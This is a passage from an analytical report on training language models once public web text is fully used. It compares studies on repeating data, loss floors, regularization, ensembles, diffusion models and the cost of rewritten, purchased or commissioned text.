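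Much of the conflict probably comes from how each team calculated the value of a repeat. Chai and Xiong, like Yan and colleagues, compared runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. Qin and colleagues fitted a scaling law and solved it for the amount of fresh text that would produce each observed loss. Where the curve of loss against text is nearly flat, a tiny error in the loss causes a large error in the estimated amount of text. For example, Chai and Xiong put the value of repeats at 0.85 for a model with 59 million parameters trained for two passes over 25 billion tokens, but a change of 0.002 in the loss would move that value to anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12.

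For single-epoch runs, the law fitted by Qin and colleagues was typically off by about 4% of the loss. That is eight times the increase in loss that Muennighoff and colleagues measured from repeating text for four epochs instead of using new text. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that any such error carries over into their estimate of a repeat's value. Their formula also can't represent overfitting, because it always predicts that a run with repeated text will do at least as well as a single epoch on the same text. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, 21 of the 80 runs that could be checked directly did worse than a single epoch.

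However, the choice of method explains only part of the disagreement. When Chai and Xiong applied a fitted law to their own runs, the upward trend disappeared, but no downward trend replaced it. The teams also trained their models differently. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, a form of regularization that pulls parameters towards zero, while Chai and Xiong used none. Without weight decay, overfitting is worst where there is least text per parameter. This may have made repeats look especially poor at the low end of Chai and Xiong's range and so exaggerated the rise. Jha and colleagues found no difference in the effect of repetition between 20 and 80 tokens per active parameter.

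Chai and Xiong have the better evidence on direction, at least for training without regularization. But companies use regularization, and nobody has yet repeated the direct measurement with weight decay tuned for each run.

### Paraphrases instead of repeats

A developer can also avoid exact repeats by having a language model reword each document. Qin and colleagues tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that wrote up to 16 versions of each document, in formats such as questions and answers or tables. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrases worked better than exact repeats for training models with up to about 50 million parameters, but worse from about 190 million upwards. Extrapolating, they expect paraphrasing to become ineffective at around 7 billion parameters.

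The comparison favors paraphrasing because it leaves out the compute spent on writing the paraphrases. But the model that wrote them has only 1.7 billion parameters, which is weak by current standards, and a stronger one might add more that is useful to a large model. The result is therefore a poor guide to the value of the large-scale rewriting that developers now do.

### How to repeat

Few developers repeat a whole dataset evenly. Jha and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-3 for 3.4 epochs on Wikipedia but for less than one on Common Crawl. Such selective repetition can add little loss. When Chai and Xiong drew half of a run's tokens from text that appeared twice in training, loss rose by at most 0.004 bits per byte.

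The timing of the repeats can matter more than their number. Chai and Xiong split a dataset into chunks and had models read each chunk several times in a row before moving on. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with making the same number of passes through the whole dataset. The type of text matters too. By 16 epochs, a small model trained on GitHub code was clearly worse than at its best point, while one trained on books was not, probably because code is more repetitive.

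Developers who are short of good text can also relax their filters instead of repeating text. Jha and colleagues tested this on a collection whose strict filter keeps 2.4% of the raw web text. One pass over the unfiltered text gave better results than 32 passes over the filtered text. They expect a moderate filter with a moderate number of repeats to beat both. Whether lower-quality text is worth using therefore depends partly on how many times a developer would otherwise have to repeat the better text.

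### From small models to the largest runs

These experiments are all far smaller than the runs that forecasters worry about. The 8.7-billion-parameter run by Muennighoff and colleagues took about 9 × 10²¹ operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a thousand times as many, and a run that made full use of the stock of public text would take 5 × 10²⁸, about five million times as many. Chai and Xiong trained models with up to 2 billion parameters, and fitted their formulas to models with at most 361 million.

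At 20 tokens per parameter, the run that reaches the limit would have about 20 trillion parameters and would read 100 trillion unique tokens four times. The published laws give very different results for these numbers.

| Law | Result for 20 trillion parameters and 100 trillion unique tokens |
|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | four epochs are worth 372 trillion fresh tokens, and the ceiling is 1,600 trillion |
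| Chai and Xiong | the average repeat falls to half value after about 6 epochs, which are worth about 360 trillion |
| Qin and colleagues | the ceiling is about 110 trillion |
| Lovelace and colleagues, simplest version, their own runs | the second epoch already raises the loss |
| Lovelace and colleagues, simplest version, the 2023 runs | the loss falls until about the seventh epoch |

The last two rows use the same equation and differ only in its constants, because the penalty P came out eight times larger in one set of training runs than in the other. Changing the dataset and training setup moved the stopping point from one epoch to seven, and Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm their exponents at frontier scale, so the equation can't establish when a frontier run should stop. Chai and Xiong's result seems the most reasonable guess because it depends on ratios their experiments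 covered, but it still assumes those ratios mean the same thing for models tens of thousands of times larger.

The value of repeated tokens affects the forecast less than the table suggests. If repetition did not help the largest models at all, the effective stock would shrink from about 370 trillion tokens to the 100 trillion of usable text. With datasets growing 2.7-fold a year, the largest run would reach the limit about 16 months sooner.

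## How the cost of improvement rises when the text is fixed

A developer who has made full use of public text can still use more compute to train a larger model. Under the standard scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, increasing the model size N still lowers the loss L, but by less each time. With the dataset size D fixed, only the parameter term A/N^α can shrink, so the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β. This limit is a loss floor, the lowest loss that a given training method can reach on a fixed dataset with any amount of compute.

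The run that forecasters expect to match the effective stock has 20 trillion parameters and text equivalent to 400 trillion fresh tokens. The corrected constants give a parameter term of 0.0113 and a text term of 0.0094, so the loss is 1.841 and the floor is 1.829. The table assumes that training compute then keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, and compares a developer who can only enlarge the model with one who has unlimited fresh text and increases model size and text equally.

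| Year after the crossing | Fall in loss, text fixed | Fall in loss, unlimited text | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0046 | 0.0049 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.0027 | 0.0037 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.0029 | 57% |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 0.0022 | 44% |

The first year is nearly the same for both developers because they start close to the best split between parameters and text, where a little more compute lowers the loss about equally whether it goes into one or the other. The shortage of text only starts to matter as the model becomes too large for the amount of text available.

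Improvement takes increasing amounts of compute even when text is unlimited. Each doubling of compute brings about 88% of the previous doubling's gain, so a unit of improvement takes 2.3 times as much compute as it did in the previous doubling. When the text is fixed, each doubling brings 79% of the previous gain, and the compute needed per unit rises 2.5-fold.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the standard law doesn't account for overfitting and understates how much a shortage of text hurts large models. Qin and colleagues describe a run approaching the floor as compute-bound while more passes over its text still help, data-bound once only new text would help, and model-bound when only a larger model would.

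### When more compute makes a model worse

How closely a real run follows this curve depends on how the developer trains the model. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. They began with the usual method, choosing the best number of epochs and learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for each model size. Making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they could get this way was 3.75.

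Kim and colleagues then raised the weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero. A pattern that occurs on thousands of pages keeps pushing the relevant parameters away from zero, while a phone number that occurs on one page does so only once per epoch, and its effect fades in between. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, following GPT-3. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2, or 32 times the usual value, for their two largest. Stronger weight decay also raised the number of useful epochs for the two largest models from 4 to 8.

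With these settings, every increase in model size lowered the loss, following the curve

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. The curve has three fitted constants and rests on only four model sizes, so the floor of 3.43 is an estimate.

Lovelace and colleagues found the same contrast on 250 million tokens. The table shows their results converted to losses. They used their scaling law to choose each run's model size and number of epochs, given its weight decay and compute.

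| Compute (operations) | Loss with weight decay 0.1 | Loss with weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.152 | 3.132 |
| 5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.132 | 3.075 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.141 | 3.013 |

The last doubling of compute made the model slightly worse at the usual setting but clearly better at the strong setting. The point where more compute starts to make the model worse depends on the amount of text. With 500 million tokens, tripling the compute from 10¹⁹ operations still helped a little at the usual setting.

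Strong weight decay raised the loss at every compute budget Lovelace and colleagues tried when they trained for a single epoch. This explains why developers with plenty of fresh text didn't use it.

### What each further gain costs

The curve from Kim and colleagues can be used to estimate how much compute each improvement takes. Eight epochs were best for both of their largest models, so suppose a developer trains for eight epochs (1.6 billion tokens processed) and repeatedly doubles the model's size. By the 6ND rule, each doubling also doubles the compute.

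| Parameters | Compute (10¹⁸ operations) | Loss | Gain over previous row | Extra compute per 0.01 of gain (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 5.8 | 3.514 | | |
| 1.2 billion | 11.5 | 3.472 | 0.043 | 1.3 |
| 2.4 billion | 23.0 | 3.450 | 0.021 | 5.5 |
| 4.8 billion | 46.1 | 3.440 | 0.010 | 22.2 |

When text and epochs are fixed, each doubling of model size N adds twice as much compute as the one before and brings about half the gain, so the compute needed per unit of gain rises roughly fourfold. In general, the compute per unit of gain grows in proportion to N^(1+α). An α of 1.02 gives a factor of 4.1 per doubling, while the standard law's 0.348 gives 2.5.

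A high α means that larger models improve quickly at first, but also that they soon get close to the floor. The 0.6-billion-parameter model is only 0.084 above the floor, and the first doubling closes half of that gap.

Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters for this curve, so the last two rows are extrapolations. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds also moved the estimated floor by up to 0.02, about as much as the gain from 1.2 to 2.4 billion parameters. The fourfold rise per doubling is therefore a better guide than the exact losses.

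### Lower floors from the same text

The floor of 3.43 is the limit for a single model of any size trained in one particular way. Kim and colleagues got below it with an ensemble, a group of models that each start from different random parameters and read the text in a different order. The ensemble averages its members' predictions for each token. Three models with 300 million parameters each were already enough to get below 3.43.

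Kim and colleagues suggest an explanation from earlier theoretical work. When several clues in a passage could each predict the next word, a single model tends to learn only one of them, and models trained separately learn different ones.

The best settings for an ensemble differ from the best settings for one model. Training each member for more epochs with less weight decay makes it overfit slightly and do worse on its own, but improves a large ensemble.

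| Method on 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss |
|---|---|
| Usual method | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, ever larger model | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Ever more models of ever larger size | 3.17 |

Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17, and 2.29 times as much to reach 3.43. Both figures assume unlimited compute. Among the models they trained, the best single one did as well as the usual method would with 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as it would with 3.75 times as much.

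However, the developer uses about 47 times as much compute to get the benefit of 3.75 times as much text. For ensembles, the team generally doubled the number of epochs that was best for a single model, which means 16 epochs for models of this size. Training five such models would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. The 600-million-parameter model took 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations with the four epochs that Kim and colleagues found best for the usual method.

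The extra compute goes mostly into training, because distillation can pass much of the benefit to a small model. Kim and colleagues had eight models of 300 million parameters generate text together, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly and 3.32 for the ensemble. Even a single teacher of the same size produced a student with a loss of about 3.43. All of these models used the same 200 million tokens of human text.

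It is uncertain whether these savings would hold at the scale of the web, because 100 trillion usable tokens is about 60,000 times the largest dataset Kim and colleagues tested. When they repeated their experiments on up to 1.6 billion tokens, the best losses of the three main methods fell at similar rates as text increased. If that pattern held, the saving would stay fivefold, which at the scale of the whole stock would be worth about 20 months of dataset growth at the recent rate.

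Other fits give very different results when extrapolated that far. Xu and colleagues estimate the lowest loss a well-regularized model can reach as 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125, where U is billions of unique tokens. At 100 trillion tokens, this gives a loss of 0.84, which means the model typically assigns the right token a probability of 43%. The fits by Kim and colleagues level off at 1.89 to 1.96 even with unlimited text, which corresponds to a probability of about 15%. The two teams' losses may not be strictly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that small experiments can't yet establish the lowest loss achievable with the whole web.

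### The dispute over diffusion models

Some researchers have tried to lower the floor by changing the training task. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead trains on passages with a random share of the tokens hidden, and predicts the hidden tokens from the visible text on both sides. Each pass over a page hides different tokens, so the model trains on a somewhat different task each time.

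Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. After one epoch, the diffusion models were far behind. But on 100 million tokens they kept improving for 500 epochs and reached a loss of 3.55, while the autoregressive models did best at 50 epochs, with a loss of 3.71.

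Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same advantage in larger models. They trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens for 96 epochs. The larger autoregressive models scored worse than the smaller ones, while the larger diffusion models scored better. The diffusion models also overfitted after enough passes, however, and they needed over 100 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach their best results.

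Both teams credited diffusion training itself. Prabhudesai and colleagues showed that an autoregressive model came close to diffusion when it trained on each passage in 16 different token orders. But they kept weight decay at 0.1 for every model, the setting at which autoregressive models overfit most easily.

Xu and colleagues therefore raised the weight decay for both kinds of model, using 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens.

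| Model | Loss with usual weight decay | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Diffusion's lead disappeared, and the two kinds of model were also about equal at 140 and 664 million parameters. The autoregressive model's lead of 0.06 doesn't show that it is better, because only an upper bound on the diffusion model's loss can be calculated, and the true loss may be lower. Xu and colleagues also tuned the autoregressive model more thoroughly.

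An earlier experiment supports this. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. On six language tests, the ordinary autoregressive model averaged 46.8% and the diffusion model 48.1%. Raising the autoregressive model's weight decay to 0.5 increased its average to 50.0%. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, it averaged 51.3%.

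Ni and colleagues had also tried dropout, which helped but didn't close the gap. Their models had only about one unique token per parameter, compared with five for Gao and colleagues, so diffusion may keep an advantage only when unique text is very scarce. Neither Ni and colleagues nor Prabhudesai and colleagues tested strong weight decay, so the comparison by Xu and colleagues is the fairest so far. Most of diffusion's advantage probably came from regularization that autoregressive models can get with less compute.

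Even the original evidence for diffusion suggests that it would be of little use once a training run uses all the public text. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that the compute diffusion needs to overtake autoregressive training grows as the 2.174th power of the amount of unique text, so doubling the text requires 4.5 times the compute. For 100 trillion tokens, their formula gives about 5 × 10³² operations, ten thousand times the compute of the run that forecasters expect to match the stock. Such a long extrapolation can't be precise, but it suggests that diffusion is more useful for small collections, such as clinical records or text in a rare language, than for the whole web.

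### A slope for the field, a floor for each method

For the field as a whole, the evidence supports the claim that developers face rising costs rather than a sudden stop. The claim is easiest to defend at the point where a run's dataset matches the stock of public text, because nothing in the scaling laws changes abruptly there. Under the standard law, progress in the first year afterwards is almost normal.

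More compute is less certain to keep helping. Kim and colleagues showed that it can, but only with much stronger regularization than developers normally use. A company that simply made its existing kind of model larger could see progress stop or reverse. It would probably notice this in small test runs and change its settings before paying for a large one, so it risks a wasted experiment more than a lasting halt.

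Any one method can improve a model only up to a limit. On the curve from Kim and colleagues, doubling the model's size five times from 0.6 billion parameters would use up 97% of the possible gain, and each doubling would quadruple the cost per unit of gain. A company would stop well before the limit, once the next gain cost more than it was worth or more than buying or generating extra text.

The slope therefore continues only if researchers keep finding methods with lower floors. They have done so repeatedly on small datasets, mostly with techniques older than large language models. But a company can't buy an undiscovered method at a known price, as it can buy processors, so a cost curve drawn across methods depends partly on luck. No method can get below E, the loss of a perfect predictor.

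### Abilities can improve while loss gets worse

Loss is an imperfect measure of what users get from a model, especially when the model has trained on the same text many times. Ni and colleagues trained an autoregressive model with a billion parameters on 1.5 billion tokens for 64 epochs. Its loss on unseen text began to rise, but its scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving.

This can happen because a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer the model gives the highest probability. Suppose the probability of the right answer falls from 20% to 10%, and the probability of a wrong answer falls from 10% to 2%. The loss on the right answer rises from 1.6 to 2.3, but the right answer is now five times as likely as the wrong one, instead of twice as likely. Ni and colleagues measured a widening gap of this kind. They think repetition makes a model overconfident about some tokens,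 which raises the loss sharply when the model is wrong but often doesn't change its answer.

The benefit eventually ends. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the ordinary autoregressive model's loss began to rise after about 28 epochs, and its test scores began to fall after about 84.

When regularization limits overfitting, loss is a better guide to test results. Qin and colleagues found that runs with fresh, repeated and paraphrased text fell on the same curve relating loss to test results. Kim and colleagues chose their methods by loss alone and ran the tests only at the end. Their best ensemble beat the best model from the usual method by an average of 9% on three tests of science and everyday reasoning.

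Tests can also exaggerate small improvements. Xu and colleagues lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by 0.03 by hiding random parts of its input during training. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45.1% to 55.3%, but guessing gets 50% on that test. The other results were mixed and mostly small, so the BoolQ gain is weak evidence of how much a 0.03 reduction in loss improves a model.

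### From millions of tokens to trillions

These experiments used tiny datasets, and one of them shows that the remedies may not carry over directly to larger models. Kim and colleagues trained Meta's finished Llama 3.2 3B model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly better than the 39.2% that one model reached after training on the full 73-billion-token collection with its creators' settings. Repetition and ensembling both helped, but stronger weight decay did not. Much of the improvement came from using smaller batches, so the result doesn't mean that training in general can reach the same performance with one-eighteenth of the text.

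The small experiments also had much less text relative to model size than a run at the crossing would have. Such a run would have 0.2 parameters per unique token. In the experiments on 200 million tokens, the 600-million-parameter model had 3 parameters per unique token and the 1.4-billion-parameter model had 7. The usual method stopped improving somewhere between those two model sizes.

With 100 trillion usable tokens, a model with 3 parameters per token would have 300 trillion parameters. Training it for four epochs would take about 7 × 10²⁹ operations, 14 times as much as the run at the crossing. If the ratio of parameters to text determines when the usual settings fail, and compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, they would start to fail about two years after the crossing.

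## What further text costs once the public web is fully used

A developer whose training run already fully uses the public web can still get more text, at prices from a few cents to thousands of dollars per million tokens. Economists call a list of these sources, ordered by price, a supply schedule.

| Source | Rough price per million tokens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Web text that filters reject | almost nothing | poor quality |
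| Rewrites by a small model | $0.06 to $0.13 | few new facts |
| Rewrites by a large model | $1.80 to $7.50 | seldom better than a small model's |
| Used books, bought and scanned | about $110 | limited supply |
| Licensed forum posts | about $600 for a year | small amounts of text |
| Newly commissioned writing | $1,700 to $5,000 | a useful amount costs hundreds of billions |
| Private messages | no market price | privacy |

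Some of these prices depend on the cost of computing. Interconnects put the full cost of 2,000 to 5,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 processors at $60 million a year, or about $1.40 to $3.40 per processor-hour. The estimates here use $2 per processor-hour.

The developer must also pay for training on the text. If processors run at 40% of their top speed, training on a million tokens costs about $0.41 for a model with 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It would cost about $170 for the 20-trillion-parameter model that would match the stock of public text. Text at $100 per million tokens would therefore multiply the cost of today's runs but add less than 60% to the cost of the larger model's run.

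### Text that filters reject

Filters discard 60 to 90% of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens. Developers have already crawled much of the discarded text, so using it costs them little beyond the training itself.

To measure how much worse rejected text is, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 tests. Models trained on pages that a classifier rated as highly educational averaged 11.8, and those trained on the lowest-rated pages averaged 8.8. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding poorer pages to the best 10% of the web helped no more than repeating the best pages. Rejected text is probably worth using only after the best pages have been repeated many times, as the results from Jha and colleagues also suggest.

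Poor pages are more useful when rewritten. When Niklaus and colleagues had a model turn them into tutorials and mixed the tutorials in equal parts with good pages, the score rose to 13.0, higher than for good pages alone. Rewriting good pages gave a still higher score of 14.3.

### The price of rewriting

Niklaus and colleagues then produced FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens of rewritten text. SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, turned web pages into mathematics problems, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. This took about 14,700 H100-hours, or roughly $30,000 (six cents per million tokens). An earlier project, REWIRE, used a model with 70 billion parameters and needed about 352,000 hours for 400 billion tokens, or $1.76 per million.

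A larger rewriter is seldom worth the money. In tests with Google's Gemma 3 models, text from the 1-billion-parameter model gave a score of 15.3, and text from the 27-billion-parameter model gave 14.8. Even for a student model with 6.2 billion parameters, moving from a 1-billion to a 12-billion-parameter rewriter added only 0.2 points.

Commercial prices are similar. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) quotes July 2026 prices of $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.08 per million written for a model with 8 billion parameters. A rewrite as long as its source would therefore cost $0.13 per million tokens. Interconnects put the price of a trillion tokens from GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, at about $7.5 million.

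These prices leave out development and checking. *SYNTH*, a dataset written entirely by models, took 6,145 H100-hours to produce, but *It's All Training* (2026) puts the whole project at 16,044 H100-hours, plus the use of a Google model to create examples. *Human or Synthetic?* reports spending $15.56 to generate one dataset and $1,052.67 to have a larger model judge it. That dataset was for post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour. Developers check individual examples more closely at that stage than they could with trillions of tokens.

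### Ten operations instead of six

Rewriting costs much more if the rewriter is as large as the model being trained. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, included this cost in a scaling law. A rewriter with M parameters uses about 2M operations to read each token of the original and 2M to write each new one. If a fraction f of the D training tokens are rewrites, the total compute is

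C = 6ND + 4MfD

If the rewriter has the same number of parameters, N, as the target model, producing a rewritten token and training on it takes 10N operations, compared with 6N for training on a natural token. With SmolLM2 as the rewriter and a target model of 22 billion parameters, a rewritten token takes only 5% more computation than a natural one.

The formula assumes that rewrites are as long as their sources. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708 tokens, while documents in the source collection averaged 1,243. At those lengths, the rewriter reads more tokens than it writes, and the compute per rewritten token is about 11.5N.

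To predict the loss, Roberts and colleagues extended the standard law:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(f) + F

E now depends on the share of rewrites in the training mixture, because loss stays higher when that mixture differs from the test text. F is Lovelace and colleagues' penalty for repetition, applied only to the natural text.

They first studied developers with plenty of natural text, using FinePhrase for the rewrites. The best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to a predicted 32% at 10²². They tested this prediction by training four models with 22 billion parameters on 0, 32, 50 and 100% rewrites. The 32% model had the lowest loss across 16 collections of text, at 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for natural text alone. For mathematics and code, the best share reached 100%.

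The second experiment resembles the situation after the web is fully used. Roberts and colleagues gave every model the same 5 billion natural tokens. For each model size, they trained a rewriter of that size on one pass over this text, then taught it to rewrite using only 1,000 examples from a stronger model. They compared training on mixtures of natural and rewritten text with training on natural text alone, at equal total compute equivalent to 3 to 24 passes over the natural text.

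A model with 3 billion parameters got worse after three epochs on natural text alone. Adding rewrites lowered the loss at every budget, and the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest. On general question answering, though, natural text alone remained better up to six epochs' worth of compute.

A rewriter that has learned almost everything from the same 5 billion tokens can't add many facts, but it can restate the existing ones in other forms. The model being trained then has to predict those facts from different surrounding words instead of memorising one page. The results for the 1-billion-parameter model are especially relevant because it had five unique tokens per parameter, the same ratio as the run that would match the public stock.

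### Do rewrites help large models?

Qin and colleagues predicted that paraphrases would stop helping at around 7 billion parameters, but they still improved the 22-billion-parameter model. The rewriting model isn't the reason for this discrepancy, since both teams used SmolLM2 and similar formats.

Part of the improvement came from what SmolLM2 had learned from its own 11 trillion training tokens, which included much more code than the experiment's natural text did. A third of the average improvement came from one of the 16 collections, made up of computer code. On C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, the loss was 0.827 without rewrites and 0.828 with them.

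Even in the C4 result, rewrites replaced almost a third of the natural text without noticeably raising the loss, so they must have been nearly as useful there as fresh pages. Roberts and colleagues also trained a large model, whereas Qin and colleagues extrapolated from small ones. The evidence therefore favours rewriting, but it leaves out the case that matters most after the crossing, a very large model that is short of text and has no better-informed rewriter. Roberts and colleagues tested those conditions only up to 3 billion parameters.

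### More from a small collection

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) adapted the rewriter to what the model still had to learn. Their method, SynPro, trains the model until it stops improving, then adjusts the rewriter and generates a new version of the whole collection. The rewriter gets a higher reward for text that is well written, faithful to its source and useful to the model at that point.

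The models were given about a tenth of the text that the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule calls for. The methods were compared by estimating, for each, how much unique text a model would need in a single pass to reach the same average accuracy on nine tests.

| Parameters | Natural tokens available | Equivalent unique text with repetition | Equivalent unique text with SynPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion |
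| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion |

The two larger models outscored models trained on roughly 60 to 70 billion unique tokens. These scores probably overstate how much SynPro can get from a page, because some of its rewrites are questions and answers, like the tests. The 2-billion-parameter model did better than its counterpart on a commonsense quiz but worse on HellaSwag, a test of continuing ordinary passages. At 1.1 billion parameters, SynPro also produced a lower loss on unseen web text than repetition did (2.771 versus 2.855), so the gain isn't only due to the test format.

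SynPro uses more processor-hours than repetition for the same number of training tokens, but the ratio falls as the trained model grows. It was five to one at 400 million parameters and 2.6 to one at 1.1 billion. SynPro kept most of its benefit when Yu and Xiong built the rewriter from their own 400-million-parameter model, although they still used other companies' models to help score its output.

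### The risk of training on model output

Using an unreliable model to rewrite documents can add many errors to a dataset. Yu and Xiong had an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters turn documents into questions and answers, and 57% of the results contained a wrong or unsupported answer. After they trained the model with a reward for faithfulness, 96% of its results were faithful.

Rewriting can also make text too uniform. Niklaus and colleagues collected 10,000 mathematics problems from Alibaba's Qwen3, and 7,619 began with "Problem:". SmolLM2 was less reliable and gave complete solutions in only 68% of a smaller sample, but models trained on its more varied text performed better. Even Yu and Xiong's faithful rewrites were somewhat more predictable than human writing.

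Mixing human text with rewrites limits the damage. For all four FinePhrase formats, models trained on half rewrites and half original pages did better than models trained only on rewrites. For tutorials, the mix scored 14.3, compared with 12.3 for rewrites alone. Most of the difference came from tests of everyday language and common sense. Mixtures with 10 to 90% rewrites beat the best natural collection, and performance peaked between 60 and 80%.

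These experiments mostly cover one generation of rewriting, starting from pages that people wrote. In the work on model collapse that Villalobos and colleagues cite, text became more uniform and unrealistic over repeated generations. A developer can avoid repeated generations by always rewriting human originals. Roberts and colleagues kept only pages collected before 2023 to reduce the amount of machine-written text. The effects of rewriting pages from a web largely written by other models are much less clear.

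### Books, archives and messages

Unlike rewriting, buying text can add facts that the web doesn't contain. A novel of 70,000 words has about 87,500 tokens. Assuming a used copy costs $10 to buy and scan, the text costs about $110 per million tokens. Google counted some 130 million different books in 2010, which at that length would hold about 11 trillion tokens. Books are fairly cheap, but even all of them would add only about a tenth to the usable web. Scanning can also destroy rare copies.

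Copying books illegally has been far more expensive. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 covered roughly 500,000 books at about $3,000 each. For books the length of that novel, this comes to $34,000 per million tokens, about 300 times the assumed cost of buying and scanning them.

Licence prices for online archives fall between these two. Interconnects reported a rumour that Reddit's data contracts cost about $60 million a year. Reddit makes up 3.4% of Dolma's roughly 3 trillion tokens, which suggests an archive of about 100 billion tokens and a price of about $600 per million tokens for one year. The true price per token may be lower, because Dolma includes only filtered posts and a licence also covers new ones. Interconnects suggested that AI companies sign such deals largely to avoid lawsuits.

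Private messages don't have a comparable price. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that messaging apps hold about a quadrillion tokens, but call training on such text "a grave violation" of users' privacy. A model trained on private messages could reveal their contents to strangers. The company that runs an app already has the messages, so its costs would come from lawsuits and lost users. Other developers can't buy the messages at any normal price.

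### Ten million typists

Villalobos and colleagues considered paying people to write new text. If 10 million people typed 40 words a minute for eight hours every day, they would produce

10,000,000 × 40 × 60 × 8 × 365 ≈ 70 trillion words

a year, or about 88 trillion tokens. At an assumed salary of $30,000 each, the wages would come to $300 billion, or roughly $3,400 per million tokens. With 250 working days instead of 365, the price rises to $5,000.

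Such a workforce of typists would nearly double the amount of usable web text, but at recent growth rates that would delay running out by less than eight months. Generating text with models is far cheaper. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, about half of what the typists would produce.

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, made a deliberately low estimate of the cost of writing existing datasets from scratch. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, which gives about $1,700 per million tokens. Even at that rate, writing the datasets of the 64 models they studied would have cost at least ten times as much as training the models. For three of the ten companies they examined, the cost would have exceeded a year's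 revenue.

Both estimates assume that people type without stopping to think. Kandpal and Raffel note that the 15th edition of the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, with about 40 million words, cost $32 million to produce. At $640,000 per million tokens, that is nearly 200 times the price of commissioned typing. Paying for new writing makes sense for small amounts of expert text that isn't available elsewhere, but not as a replacement for the web.

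### When to switch

Another source is worth using when it lowers the loss more cheaply than another pass over the existing text. If training on a token once costs c, then under the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, getting the benefit of one fresh token from another pass after R repeats costs c × e^(R/R∗), where R∗ is about 15.

Suppose the developer buys new text at price p per token and reads it as often as the old text. Each new token then costs p + c(1 + R) and is worth 1 + R∗(1 − e^(−R/R∗)) fresh tokens. Buying it is cheaper than another pass when

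p/c < (1 + R∗)(e^(R/R∗) − 1) − R

The table shows the highest price per million tokens that meets this condition.

| Passes already made | Highest p/c | 49 billion active parameters | 20 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | $0.22 | $90 |
| 8 | 2.5 | $1.00 | $420 |
| 16 | 12.5 | $5 | $2,100 |
| 32 | 79 | $33 | $13,000 |

For a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, cheap rewriting becomes worthwhile within four passes if the rewrites are about as good as fresh text. Licences and commissioned writing cost too much even after 32 passes. A 20-trillion-parameter model justifies much higher prices because each extra pass is so expensive. Its developer could pay for scanned books after about five passes, Reddit's archive after nine or ten, and the typists after about 19.

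Developers should probably switch sooner than this, because the formula doesn't account for overfitting. With the lower R∗ of 7.75 from Lovelace and colleagues, the acceptable price after four passes doubles. Chai and Xiong point out that when repeats lose value, the latest pass is worth less than the average one, so a developer who looks only at the average will switch too late. Text is also cheaper than in the table if the developer can use it in several models. For example, a licence used for ten similar runs costs a tenth of its price per run.

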